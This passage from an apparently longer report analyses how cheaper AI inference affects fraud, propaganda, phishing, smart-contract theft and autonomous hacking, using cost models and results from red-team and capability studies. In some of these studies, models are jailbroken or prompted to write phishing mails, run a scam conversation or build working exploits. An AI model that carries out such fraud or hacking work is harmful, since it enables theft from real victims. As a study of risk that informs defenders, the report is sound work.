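The discussion so far has assumed that defenders don't react. Two papers from 2026 use game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's, to analyze what happens when defenders respond to cheap attacks.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who each choose how much AI to deploy. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also weakens the defender's AI, because attackers learn to get round it. This second effect matters more as the defender deploys more AI.

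Bono's main result concerns a defender with *M* systems to protect and a fixed capacity for examining warnings, split equally among them. Let *A* be the effect of the first unit of attack AI and *B* that of the first unit of defensive AI when there is only one system. Let *γ* run from 0, if a warning on one system is no help in protecting the others, to 1, if it helps them all equally. Before either side has deployed any AI, the effect of a unit of attack AI relative to a unit of defensive AI is:

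$$\frac{A}{B}\times\frac{M}{1+\gamma(M-1)}$$

Suppose that *A*/*B* is 0.2 and the defender has ten systems. If warnings aren't shared, the ratio is 2, so the attacker's AI has twice the effect of the defender's. If warnings are fully shared, the ratio is 0.2, however many systems there are. The ratio doesn't include prices, because Bono measures AI in units deployed rather than dollars. Price affects how many units each side buys, and a price drop that helps both sides equally doesn't by itself favour the attacker.

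Bono adds that when the defender shares warnings well, an attacker with a lot to gain will switch to simpler methods that set off fewer warnings rather than give up. He also suggests, as an economic argument rather than a result of the model, that companies spend too much on pushing attackers towards other companies and too little on sharing warnings with each other. His proof that the contest settles at a single outcome is doubtful because it lets the attacker anticipate the defender's reply in a game where neither side moves first, but the ratio doesn't depend on that proof.

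*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats price more directly. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender of an AI system chooses how fast to find flaws (rate *m*) and how fast to repair the damage after a break-in (rate *μ*). The attacker sees these choices and decides how much effort to put into finding a flaw before the defender does.

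A small unit of effort gives the attacker a chance of about *r*/*m* of winning the race, where *r* is the rate at which a unit of effort finds flaws. A successful break-in lasts 1/*μ* on average and is worth *v* for each unit of time. The expected gain from the first unit of effort is therefore *vr*/(*mμ*). If a unit of effort costs *c*, the attacker stays away when

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}$$

The same decision rule applies here, but the defender controls part of the gain. To keep the attacker away if *c* falls tenfold, the defender has to find flaws ten times as fast, repair damage ten times as fast, or do both about 3.2 times as fast. But *c* includes all the costs of the search, so a cheaper model reduces it tenfold only if inference accounts for nearly all of them.

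Majumdar and Chavan calculate the defender's best choices at different attack costs. The table uses their invented values. The defender's total cost is its spending on extra protection plus its expected losses.

| Cost of a unit of attack effort | Chance of a break-in | Defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 2.58 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 3.71 |
| 0.125 | 73% | 4.10 |

As the attack cost falls from 4 to 0.6, no attacks occur, but the defender must spend more and more to prevent them. Below 0.6, complete deterrence costs more than it is worth, so the defender accepts some break-ins and spends mainly on ending them quickly. Someone who counted only attacks would see no effect as the cost fell from 4 to 0.6, then a large effect when it next halved. The numbers aren't fitted to real attacks, and the attacker in the model can see how good the defences are, so the pattern is more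 informative than the exact threshold.

The defender's prices matter too. If *L* is the defender's loss per unit of time during a break-in and *κ* the cost of raising the discovery rate by one unit, deterrence is worth buying whenever

$$\kappa \le \frac{Lc}{2vr}$$

If cheaper inference cuts *κ* and *c* by the same factor, this condition doesn't change. The defender needs much faster discovery, but each unit of discovery costs proportionately less.

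Researchers disagree about whether AI helps attackers and defenders equally. *Deception and Detection* argues that defenders have more to gain from automation than attackers, whose work depends on creative deception. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that the most powerful capabilities need more and more inference. Defenders may be unable to afford them across all their systems, while an attacker can still afford to use them against one. The defenders' disadvantage should shrink as the price of a given capability falls, but each new, expensive frontier model could bring it back.

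## Does cheap inference increase fraud, propaganda and automated theft?

Cheaper inference could greatly increase propaganda posts, scam messages and automated searches for flaws in financial software, because all three involve a huge number of attempts that each earn little. The size of the increase depends largely on whether a person still has to work on each attempt.

### Propaganda with and without a reviewer

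In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) compared paying people to write social media posts with paying them to review a model's drafts. Let *w* be a writer's hourly wage and *L* the number of posts they write in an hour, so that a handwritten post costs *w*/*L*. Someone reviewing drafts works *α* times as fast as someone writing posts. Each draft costs *IC* in inference, and a share *p* of the drafts is good enough to use. Using the model is cheaper when

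$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L}+IC\right)<\frac{w}{L}$$

The bracket is the cost of generating and reviewing one draft, and dividing by *p* adds the cost of the rejected ones.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from reporting on Russian operations, which gave an average cost of $0.44 per handwritten post. If reviewing a draft is five times as fast as writing a post (*α* = 5), the review costs 8.8 cents. Inference adds one cent per draft (*IC* = $0.01), a typical figure for 2023. If half the drafts are usable (*p* = 0.5), each usable post costs about $0.20.

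| Arrangement | Cost per post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Person writes everything | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| Person reviews drafts, half usable | $0.196 | $1.96 million |
| Same, with inference ten times cheaper | $0.178 | $1.78 million |
| Same as the second row, but 90% usable | $0.109 | $1.09 million |
| No review | $0.01 | $100,000 |
| No review, with inference ten times cheaper | $0.001 | $10,000 |

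When a person reviews each draft, a tenfold fall in the price of inference saves only 9%, because the reviewer's time makes up nine-tenths of the cost of a draft. A better model that raises the share of usable drafts to 90% saves 44%, because the reviewer spends less time on unusable ones. Musser varied the assumptions 10,000 times and found that, on average, a model became worth using once about a quarter of its drafts were usable.

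Removing the reviewer saves $1.86 million. Inference is then nearly the whole cost of each extra post, so a tenfold fall in its price cuts that cost by about 90%, but this saves only another $90,000. The possible saving is even smaller at current prices. In September 2026, xAI charged $0.50 per million output tokens for Grok-4.1-Fast. At that price, ten million posts of 40 tokens each would cost about $200, plus the cost of prompts and any hidden reasoning. That amount would stop few organisations that could run such a campaign.

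Musser also asked whether developers could make propaganda expensive again by monitoring their models and banning propagandists. In his cost model, each ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If the only alternative is writing by hand, frequent bans can cancel the whole saving from using a language model. But a propagandist who can download an open-weight model will switch to it once bans add more to the cost of a post than the open model's lower quality would. If 45% of the open model's drafts are usable, compared with 50% for the monitored one, a post costs 21.8 cents instead of 19.6. Monitoring can therefore add at most about $220,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign. Musser's own estimate, for an open model that performs 90% as well, is under $250,000.

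### Phishing emails

Phishing emails are meant to get people to click on a harmful link or give away information such as a password. Personalised ones work better but take longer to write. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could do this work. The 101 participants, recruited mostly through universities, expected targeted marketing emails. Ordinary spam got 12% of recipients to click, and emails by human experts got 54%. Emails that a model had researched and written for each person also got 54%, or 56% when a person could edit them. The groups of about 25 people were too small to rank the last three methods, but all three clearly did better than spam.

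Each automated email cost about four cents in inference and one cent for internet domains. Heiding and colleagues also counted a minute of the sender's time, worth nine cents at the average Russian wage. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks led to a payoff, averaging $136. An email then brings in

$$0.538 \times 0.0235 \times \$136 \approx \$1.72$$

for a total cost of 14 cents. Researching and writing one by hand took 34 minutes, worth about $3 at the same wage, so a handmade email would lose money even if it worked as well. Automation makes the difference between loss and profit here, and a further fall in the price of inference adds little. If inference became ten times cheaper, the profit per email would rise from $1.58 to $1.61.

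The lower price would turn a loss into a profit only if between 0.14% and 0.19% of clicks paid off. Building the tool also took work worth about $16,120, which the attacker would recover after 10,213 emails at the original price and about 9,990 at the lower one, a drop of about 2%. At the study's lowest payoff rate, 0.6% of clicks, the attacker would need 54,123 emails at the original price and about 48,300 at the lower one, a drop of about 11%.

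The 2.35% is the weakest figure in this calculation because it comes from legitimate online marketing. Heiding and colleagues also acknowledge that they left out the time needed to turn a click into money, so the true profit is probably lower.

Click rates also vary a great deal. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people clicked, which is 11% of the people but only 4.5% of the emails. If the other 2024 figures still held, an email with a 4.5% click rate would bring in about 14 cents, almost exactly what it cost. The cost of inference would then matter a good deal, although these emails came from shared templates and must have cost less to write.

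*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) points out that cheap drafting doesn't make every message convincing. In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), the AI-written emails that people rated as more personal tended to seem less suspicious. But *Engineered Persuasion* measured what people said they would do, and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* measured how they rated emails, so neither gives a click rate that an attacker could use for planning.

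### Scams that need a conversation

Many scams require an exchange of messages, which used to mean paying someone to write them. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether models would write the seller's messages in a common marketplace scam, in which the seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee and never delivers. Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations, with the same model playing the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

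Running both sides of the conversations cost $18.12, about 2.5 cents per payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment with DeepSeek and about 13 cents with Claude Opus, at least 26 times as much. The fee was $70, or $35 for buyers who agreed to pay half in advance, so the difference between the models was less than 0.4% of even the smaller fee. Whether a model would carry out the scam mattered far more than its price. Opus took the money in only 25 of its 120 conversations, and Grok refused in all of its own.

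Human buyers may be much harder to persuade than these buyers, which were models that had instructions to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. But a conversation with the DeepSeek seller cost less than 0.44 cents, so one $35 payment would cover the inference for about 8,000 conversations. If real conversations ran ten times as long, one payment per 800 conversations would still cover the inference.

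These costs are for a model that does the scammer's work, not one that gives advice. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai et al., 2026) found that models gave only limited useful information about fraud when testers didn't use advanced methods to get round refusals. A scammer who already knows the trick doesn't need that information and may just want the messages written.

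The price of inference has mattered more in romance-baiting scams, where the scammer spends weeks gaining someone's trust before steering them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or kept up the friendly chat, and most of this work followed scripts. The interviewees said cost was the main obstacle to automating this work, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paid access to models.

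Lower prices could therefore lead a gang to replace workers with a model. The interviews about AI took place in late 2024 and 2025. If prices for this kind of work have since fallen at anything like Epoch's rate of 13-fold a year, models may now be cheaper than the workers.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the job. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted with two partners without knowing that one was a model. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. 46% (about ten people) agreed to the model's request and 18% (about four) to the human's. The result suggests that an older model, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could keep up the friendly part of the scam for a week. It doesn't show that a model beats an experienced scammer, because the apps were different and the human partners had only six hours of training.

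### Theft from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that automatically holds and moves money on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. A flaw in one can let a stranger take the money. In a December 2025 study published by Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had AI models look for flaws in 2,849 recently created contracts that had no known ones. The models worked on simulated copies, so no real money moved.

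OpenAI's GPT-5 found two new flaws that would have let it take $3,694. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw. If inference had been just over 6% more expensive, the search would have lost money. If inference had been ten times cheaper, the same model would have made a profit of about $3,350, roughly 15 times as much, because the search would have cost only about $348.

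A lower price would also make less valuable targets worth searching. Xiao and colleagues considered only contracts whose tokens (here, units of digital currency) had at least $1,000 available for trading. Without that requirement, about 23,500 contracts passed their other filters. At $1.22 each, searching most of the poorer ones probably wouldn't be profitable. At 12 cents, a contract that held a tenth as much could be as profitable to search as the original ones, if flaws were equally common.

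The revenue estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two flaws. One was worth about $2,500, and if GPT-5 had found only that one, the search would have lost almost $1,000. The same flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more money. The amount of money in a contract can therefore affect profit more than a large change in the price of searching it.

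Newer models also need fewer tokens. Across four generations of Anthropic's Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful attack on a smart contract fell by 70.2%, which allows about 3.4 times as many successes on the same token budget. But that figure comes from contracts already known to be vulnerable. In the search for new flaws, 2,847 of the 2,849 attempts found nothing, so most of the cost came from failed attempts. The cost of finding a new flaw may therefore have fallen by either more or less than 70%.

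Price matters much less once the attacker knows where the flaw is. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) tested models on 200 contracts that thieves had already robbed, and told the models which function was vulnerable and how. It scored each model by the average share of the original thief's profit that the model took in simulation.

| Model | Inference per contract | Score | Total taken |
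|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.39 | 43.7% | $57.4 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.45 | 42.3% | $45.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.37 | 36.6% | $44.7 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 | 20.2% | $10.7 million |

Huang and colleagues conclude that cost doesn't predict performance, and the most expensive model here did worst. Using GPT-5.5 instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro would have cost about $400 more over the 200 contracts and brought in an extra $12.7 million, so nobody would choose the cheaper model for these contracts. Somebody had already found the flaws and the money is gone, so these totals don't forecast theft. But they show that a cheap model is most useful for searching thousands of contracts that probably contain nothing worth taking.

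### What else limits the number of attacks

A scammer who can write a million messages still has to deliver them. Email providers block domains that send too many emails, and Heiding and colleagues cite advice to send no more than about 100 from each. A domain costs roughly a dollar, so this adds about a cent to the cost of each email. If the price of inference fell tenfold, the domain would cost more than twice as much per email as the text.

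Filters can have a larger effect. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a detector, and it flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. If a filter stopped that share of an attacker's messages, the 14-cent email would cost about $5.13 per message delivered, more than the $1.72 it brings in. Even with inference ten times cheaper, each delivered message would cost $3.82. The detector flagged no legitimate emails, but the test included only 18, too few to show that it could filter a whole inbox without losing real mail. Attackers can also test their messages on the same models and rewrite them until they pass.

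Propagandists need accounts as well as text. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts, and that platforms remove accounts they detect. The furniture scammer also needs a listing and an account that survive moderation. A cheaper model lowers these costs only if it can also do the work of keeping accounts and listings up.

Potential victims also have limited attention. In the week-long chat study, participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the model and the rest to the human partner. If many gangs used models as attentive as this one, they would compete for the same people's time, and each might gain less than the study suggests.

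Reported losses from cyber-enabled crime have grown much more slowly than inference prices have fallen. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), which studies the use of AI agents to waste scammers' time, cites FBI figures of $20.9 billion in such losses in 2025, up 26% in a year. Many victims never report a loss, and the total includes crimes that don't use AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of cheaper models. Still, the slower growth in losses makes it unlikely that the price of inference was the main limit on fraud as a whole.

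Scammers also have to get the money out, which Herley identified as the bottleneck in stealing from bank accounts. Banks find it harder to spot a scam when the victim makes the payment, because the device and password are the right ones. They still stop some of these payments. One man who clicked in the study of older volunteers had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. In romance-baiting operations, senior staff take over to handle the final investment and launder the money. If models brought in ten times as many trusting victims, the gang would need more senior staff or would have to leave many victims waiting.

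Thefts from smart contracts avoid much of this difficulty because the loss is often instant and irreversible, as *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes. The amount of money in flawed contracts limits these thefts, and each flaw can be used to take that money only once. Cheaper searches bring in more rivals for the same money. Four days after the models found one of the two new flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. Someone else rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners. Developers can use the same models to check a contract before they release it, and this costs them less than it costs an attacker to find a flaw. A developer pays $1.22 to search one contract, while the attacker in this experiment had to search about 1,400 for each flaw.

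## In hacking tests, can cheap inference stand in for a better model?

When inference is cheap, an attacker can run a weak model many times instead of running a strong one once. This works almost as well for scams, because most models can write a passable message. But breaking into a company's network takes many steps in sequence, and a weak model may get stuck on one of them no matter how many times it tries.

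### How far the cheaper models got

In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models with older closed ones on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Each run cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

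V4-Pro, the cheapest model, completed the fewest steps. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best models at hacking even then. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5 at about half the price. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

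For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 runs with V4-Pro. V4-Pro's ten failures don't prove that all 71 would fail. If it finished the range in 1% of runs, ten runs would probably all fail, but a success would cost only $119 on average.

Such luck is unlikely because the chain is long. The table shows a hypothetical model that has reached step 11 and has the same chance of passing each of the 21 remaining steps. The chances are invented, but the price is GLM-5.2's.

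| Chance of passing each step | Runs per completion | Cost per completion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 million | $96 million |
| 80% | 108 | $5,000 |
| 95% | 3 | $135 |

A tenfold price cut divides each cost by ten, while switching to a better model that passes each step 80% of the time instead of 50% divides the cost by about 19,000. Real steps aren't equally hard, and if a model can never pass one of them, it won't finish however many times it is run. AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because a particular step was too hard or because they couldn't sustain a long task. A better harness might help with the second problem.

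The cheaper model can fully replace the better one on tasks that both can do. On the shorter tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about a forty-fifth as much.

An attacker who can't get the best model can also wait for other models to catch up. On 70 of AISI's shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it, though AISI puts less weight on this result because it has only a few ranges. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

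### What a newer model adds

A newer model can improve on an older one by solving harder tasks, by solving the same tasks more often, or by using fewer tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured all three on six benchmarks, including 71 hacking-competition tasks. Ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted the hacking tasks. The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts.

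Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on five, but they used fewer tokens on only four. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. Hacking fits this conclusion less well than the other subjects. Newer models reached many more of the hacking tasks, especially the hard ones, but their token use also fell more than on any other benchmark. The drop was similar when the researchers looked only at tasks that every model could solve.

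Cheap inference can make up for poor reliability, but it doesn't help with tasks the model always fails. If an old model succeeds in 10% of attempts and a new one in 50%, five times as many attempts with the old model will produce the same number of successes on average.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* shows the effects of both more tokens and better models, using seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the scenario The Last Ones rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, the newest. The largest gain from extra tokens, 59%, would have raised GPT-4o's average only to 2.7 steps.

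In the same figures, GPT-4o used about 5.9 million tokens for each step it completed and Opus 4.6 used about 1 million, even though the later steps are no easier than the early ones. A better model can therefore cost less per completed step at the same price per token.

On a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the most recent models in the study completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The token budget for The Last Ones was still 100 million, so the improvement on that range came from the model.

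### What extra spending buys

Spending more on inference lets a given model complete longer tasks. AISI measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon of the leading models, with the limit held at 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the sixfold gain would take about a year, so a twentyfold increase in tokens helped this model roughly as much as a year of development would have at the old limit. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average in the budget study by AISI and Irregular, so almost anyone could afford that gain.

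The conversion from spending to months of progress is rough, partly because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have also since beaten the 4.7-month trend, so the same spending may now equal fewer months of progress. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget, so a rival with a newer model and the same $10 would still be ahead. At the frontier, AISI estimates that the horizon rises from 2 hours at the lower budget limit to 14 hours at the higher one.

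In January 2026, Heelan predicted in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that a group's ability to break into networks and stay there would be limited mainly by how many tokens it can use in a given time, rather than by how many hackers it employs.

His evidence is an experiment with a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. He asked agents to write exploits under six sets of conditions. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't. The agents wrote more than 40 exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded under all six sets of conditions and Opus 4.5 under four.

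A run of 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours for the hardest task. That run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working at once, so he puts the true cost nearer $150. As the tasks got harder, he could still get solutions by using more tokens, and he ran out of budget before reaching the limit of what the models could do.

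QuickJS has less than a tenth of the code of the equivalent software in Chrome or Firefox, and Heelan acknowledges that success on QuickJS doesn't prove an agent would succeed on the larger programs. He also argues that spending can replace labour only if the agent has somewhere to try out solutions without human help and a quick, accurate, automatic way to tell whether they work. Writing exploits meets both conditions, because an exploit either performs the forbidden action or fails to.

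Money can also go into improving the agent itself. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei and other researchers at Princeton report that about $36 of computing time raised an agent's success rate on a set of hacking-competition tasks by over 40% relative to its starting rate. They tested retrying tasks, allowing more steps, rewriting the instructions after failures, retraining the model on its own successes, and reorganising how the agent works. Rewriting the instructions showed the most potential for raising risk.

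Wei gives much the same explanation as Heelan, which is that hacking tasks have a clear signal of success, so an attacker can learn from each attempt. The results differed considerably depending on whether an agent's earlier actions had a lasting effect on the environment. Simple retrying requires a clean state for each attempt, which a competition puzzle allows but a company's network usually doesn't.

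Even when restarts are free, many short attempts aren't always the best use of the money. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones at the same total cost. On TerminalBench, a test of work at a command line, the short attempts raised average success from 65.7% to 72.0%. But newer models gained less than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts. The comparison left out the hacking tasks, so it is only weak evidence about them.

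### When the expensive model is the cheaper choice

Carlini and colleagues' search for flaws with Mythos Preview is often cited as evidence that spending money gets results, but only some of the flaws it found would be useful to an attacker. Besides the $20,000 search of OpenBSD, they spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. These runs found several important flaws, including a 16-year-old one that the researchers thought would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software that keeps customers' programs separate on shared servers, but couldn't build a working exploit for it.

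The researchers' comparison with an earlier model, Opus 4.6, is more informative about price. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits, at five times the list price per token. If the two models made a similar number of attempts of similar length, each success cost about 18 times as much with Opus 4.6 as with Mythos Preview.

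Opus 4.6's two successes are too few to give a precise success rate. Even if it had succeeded seven times, each success would still have cost about five times as much as with Mythos Preview. An attacker who chose Opus 4.6, the model with the lower token price, would have paid more for each exploit.

The general rule is simple when retries are free. Suppose that an attempt costs $C_1$ with the weaker model and $C_2$ with the stronger one, and that their success rates are $R_1$ and $R_2$. The weaker model is the cheaper way to get a success when

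$$\frac{C_1}{C_2} < \frac{R_1}{R_2}$$

If a weaker model succeeds on 2% of attempts and a stronger one on 60%, the weaker model is cheaper per success only if each attempt costs less than a thirtieth as much. On easy tasks, both models succeed almost every time, so even a small discount makes the weaker one cheaper per success. On hard tasks, the weaker model's success rate falls toward zero, and so does the price per attempt at which it would still be cheaper.

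Carlini and colleagues saw a similar gap in a wider test. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten targets, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gained full control of none.

### Is security a spending contest?

Breunig drew a broader conclusion from the first results on The Last Ones, in which Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had found that models kept making progress as their budgets grew. If this continues, he argued, defenders will have to use more tokens to look for flaws in a system than attackers will. He compared this to "proof of work", in which computers on some cryptocurrency networks compete to guess a number. Skill doesn't improve the guesses, so whoever pays for more of them is more likely to win.

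Breunig thought the contest would favour popular open-source software, because the many companies that rely on it can share the cost of checking it. He added that attackers would also spend more on it, since a flaw in a popular program is worth more. He expected companies to add a stage to software development in which agents look for flaws until the budget runs out.

Breunig's estimate of $12,500 per attempt was far too high, but AISI's later, much lower prices don't refute his argument. Both sides pay less per token, so the defender still has to outspend the attacker, and he holds that the value of an exploit determines how much they spend. As Crosley points out, lower prices mainly change who can afford to attack.

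The comparison with proof of work has a different weakness. In cryptocurrency mining, every guess has the same chance of winning whichever computer makes it, but the chance that a token helps to find a flaw depends on which model produces it. McFadyen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5's progress on The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens, probably because the model had reached its limit. Breunig's premise held for the best models of April 2026 but not for weaker ones.

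The newer version of Mythos Preview that McFadyen and colleagues studied also levelled off, but at a high average number of completed steps. On the 71 competition tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. More spending therefore still improves results across varied tasks, even where a particular model has stopped making progress on one long attack.

Defenders also lower an attacker's chances when they fix the flaws they find. Suppose a company runs the best available model until the model finds almost nothing new, and fixes every flaw it found. An attacker with a weaker model then has to find something the better model missed. This can happen, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, according to AISI. But the attacker can't expect to find as many flaws per token as the defender did at the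 start.

### The cheaper models of late 2026

The gap between cheap and expensive models has changed since the July comparison. That same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a soon-to-be open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

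Kimi K3 completed the attack once, although it averaged only 17 steps. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts costs less per success than one that succeeds six times in ten if each attempt costs less than a sixth as much. But one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the required discount could be much larger or very small.

Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits for the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws from recent years. The most serious outcome is to make the browser run code of the attacker's choosing. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. A lower price per attempt would have helped little on this test.

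Within about two months, another cheap model could do much of this work. Crosley cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3, whose weights came out at the end of August, produced complete exploits on the same benchmark in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Because these success rates are so close, GLM-5.3 would cost less per exploit at almost any discount to Mythos Preview's price.

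Results on a real browser followed in the autumn, when Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reported that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of Firefox at about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

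Mythos Preview had done similar work a few months earlier. According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, Anthropic reported in June that the model could turn a published flaw into an exploit for less than $2,000 in tokens. It succeeded on 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws, the first in 31 minutes. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as unlikely or less likely to be exploited.

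The two tests used different software and different flaws, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 can do the same work for half the price. Crosley also cites one session in which a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a published Chrome fix into a working exploit for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. This was one success, so the average cost may be much higher. But all of these sums are small for a criminal group, and the models' abilities had changed more than the prices. Opus 4.6 was already cheap in the spring, but it could hardly write a Firefox exploit.

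Heelan had asked in January for tests like this, with large budgets and real, hard targets. The Firefox results support his view that automated exploit-writing would spread beyond small programs like QuickJS. But they cover only part of what he asked for, because GLM-5.3 had a published fix to work from and he wanted to know about flaws nobody had found.

XBOW, which develops automated hacking tests, has seen cheap models overtake expensive ones on some tasks. Its head of AI, Albert Ziegler, told CyberScoop in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that users can afford to run the cheaper models for longer, and that these models then outperform the frontier model. He added that this hadn't worked half a year earlier, because an open model would get lost in a long, complex task. On his account, a model has to reach a certain level of ability before its price matters.

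XBOW has a commercial interest in how well models hack, and CyberScoop gives no prices for these comparisons. But the results fit the pattern on AISI's ranges, where V4-Pro was extremely cheap and made the least progress. XBOW's tests also show how much a better model can help. In one set of tests, GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also did better without seeing a website's code than GPT-5 did with it.

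How agents share the work can matter as much as how many tokens they use. CyberScoop describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents working separately on 15 open-source projects found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, while agents that coordinated found 266 with 27 million. The coordinated agents found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens, so most of the gain probably came from coordination.

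Open-weight models still trail the best closed models by several months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months by comparing GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's hacking index with those of earlier closed models. Crosley cites a CAISI estimate of about four months for the same model. The estimates probably differ because they used different tests, and both lags are short compared with the time many organisations take to replace old systems.

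The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the two models performed about equally on three new network ranges with stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, and Mythos 5 is a closed model from June. AISI judges that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held since July. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished the hardest range, so an attacker who needed to get through it would have gained little by choosing the cheaper one.

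### When a failed attempt can end the attack

All these comparisons assume that the attacker can keep trying, as an agent can on The Last Ones. In a defended network, a single failed attempt may end the attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability *R*, and each failure has probability *d* of leading the defender to shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever getting in is again *R*/(*R* + (1 − *R*)*d*), regardless of the price of inference. The table gives that chance for models with different success rates.

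| Chance that a failure ends the attack | *R* = 2% | *R* = 10% | *R* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 29% | 69% | 95% |
| 20% | 9% | 36% | 83% |
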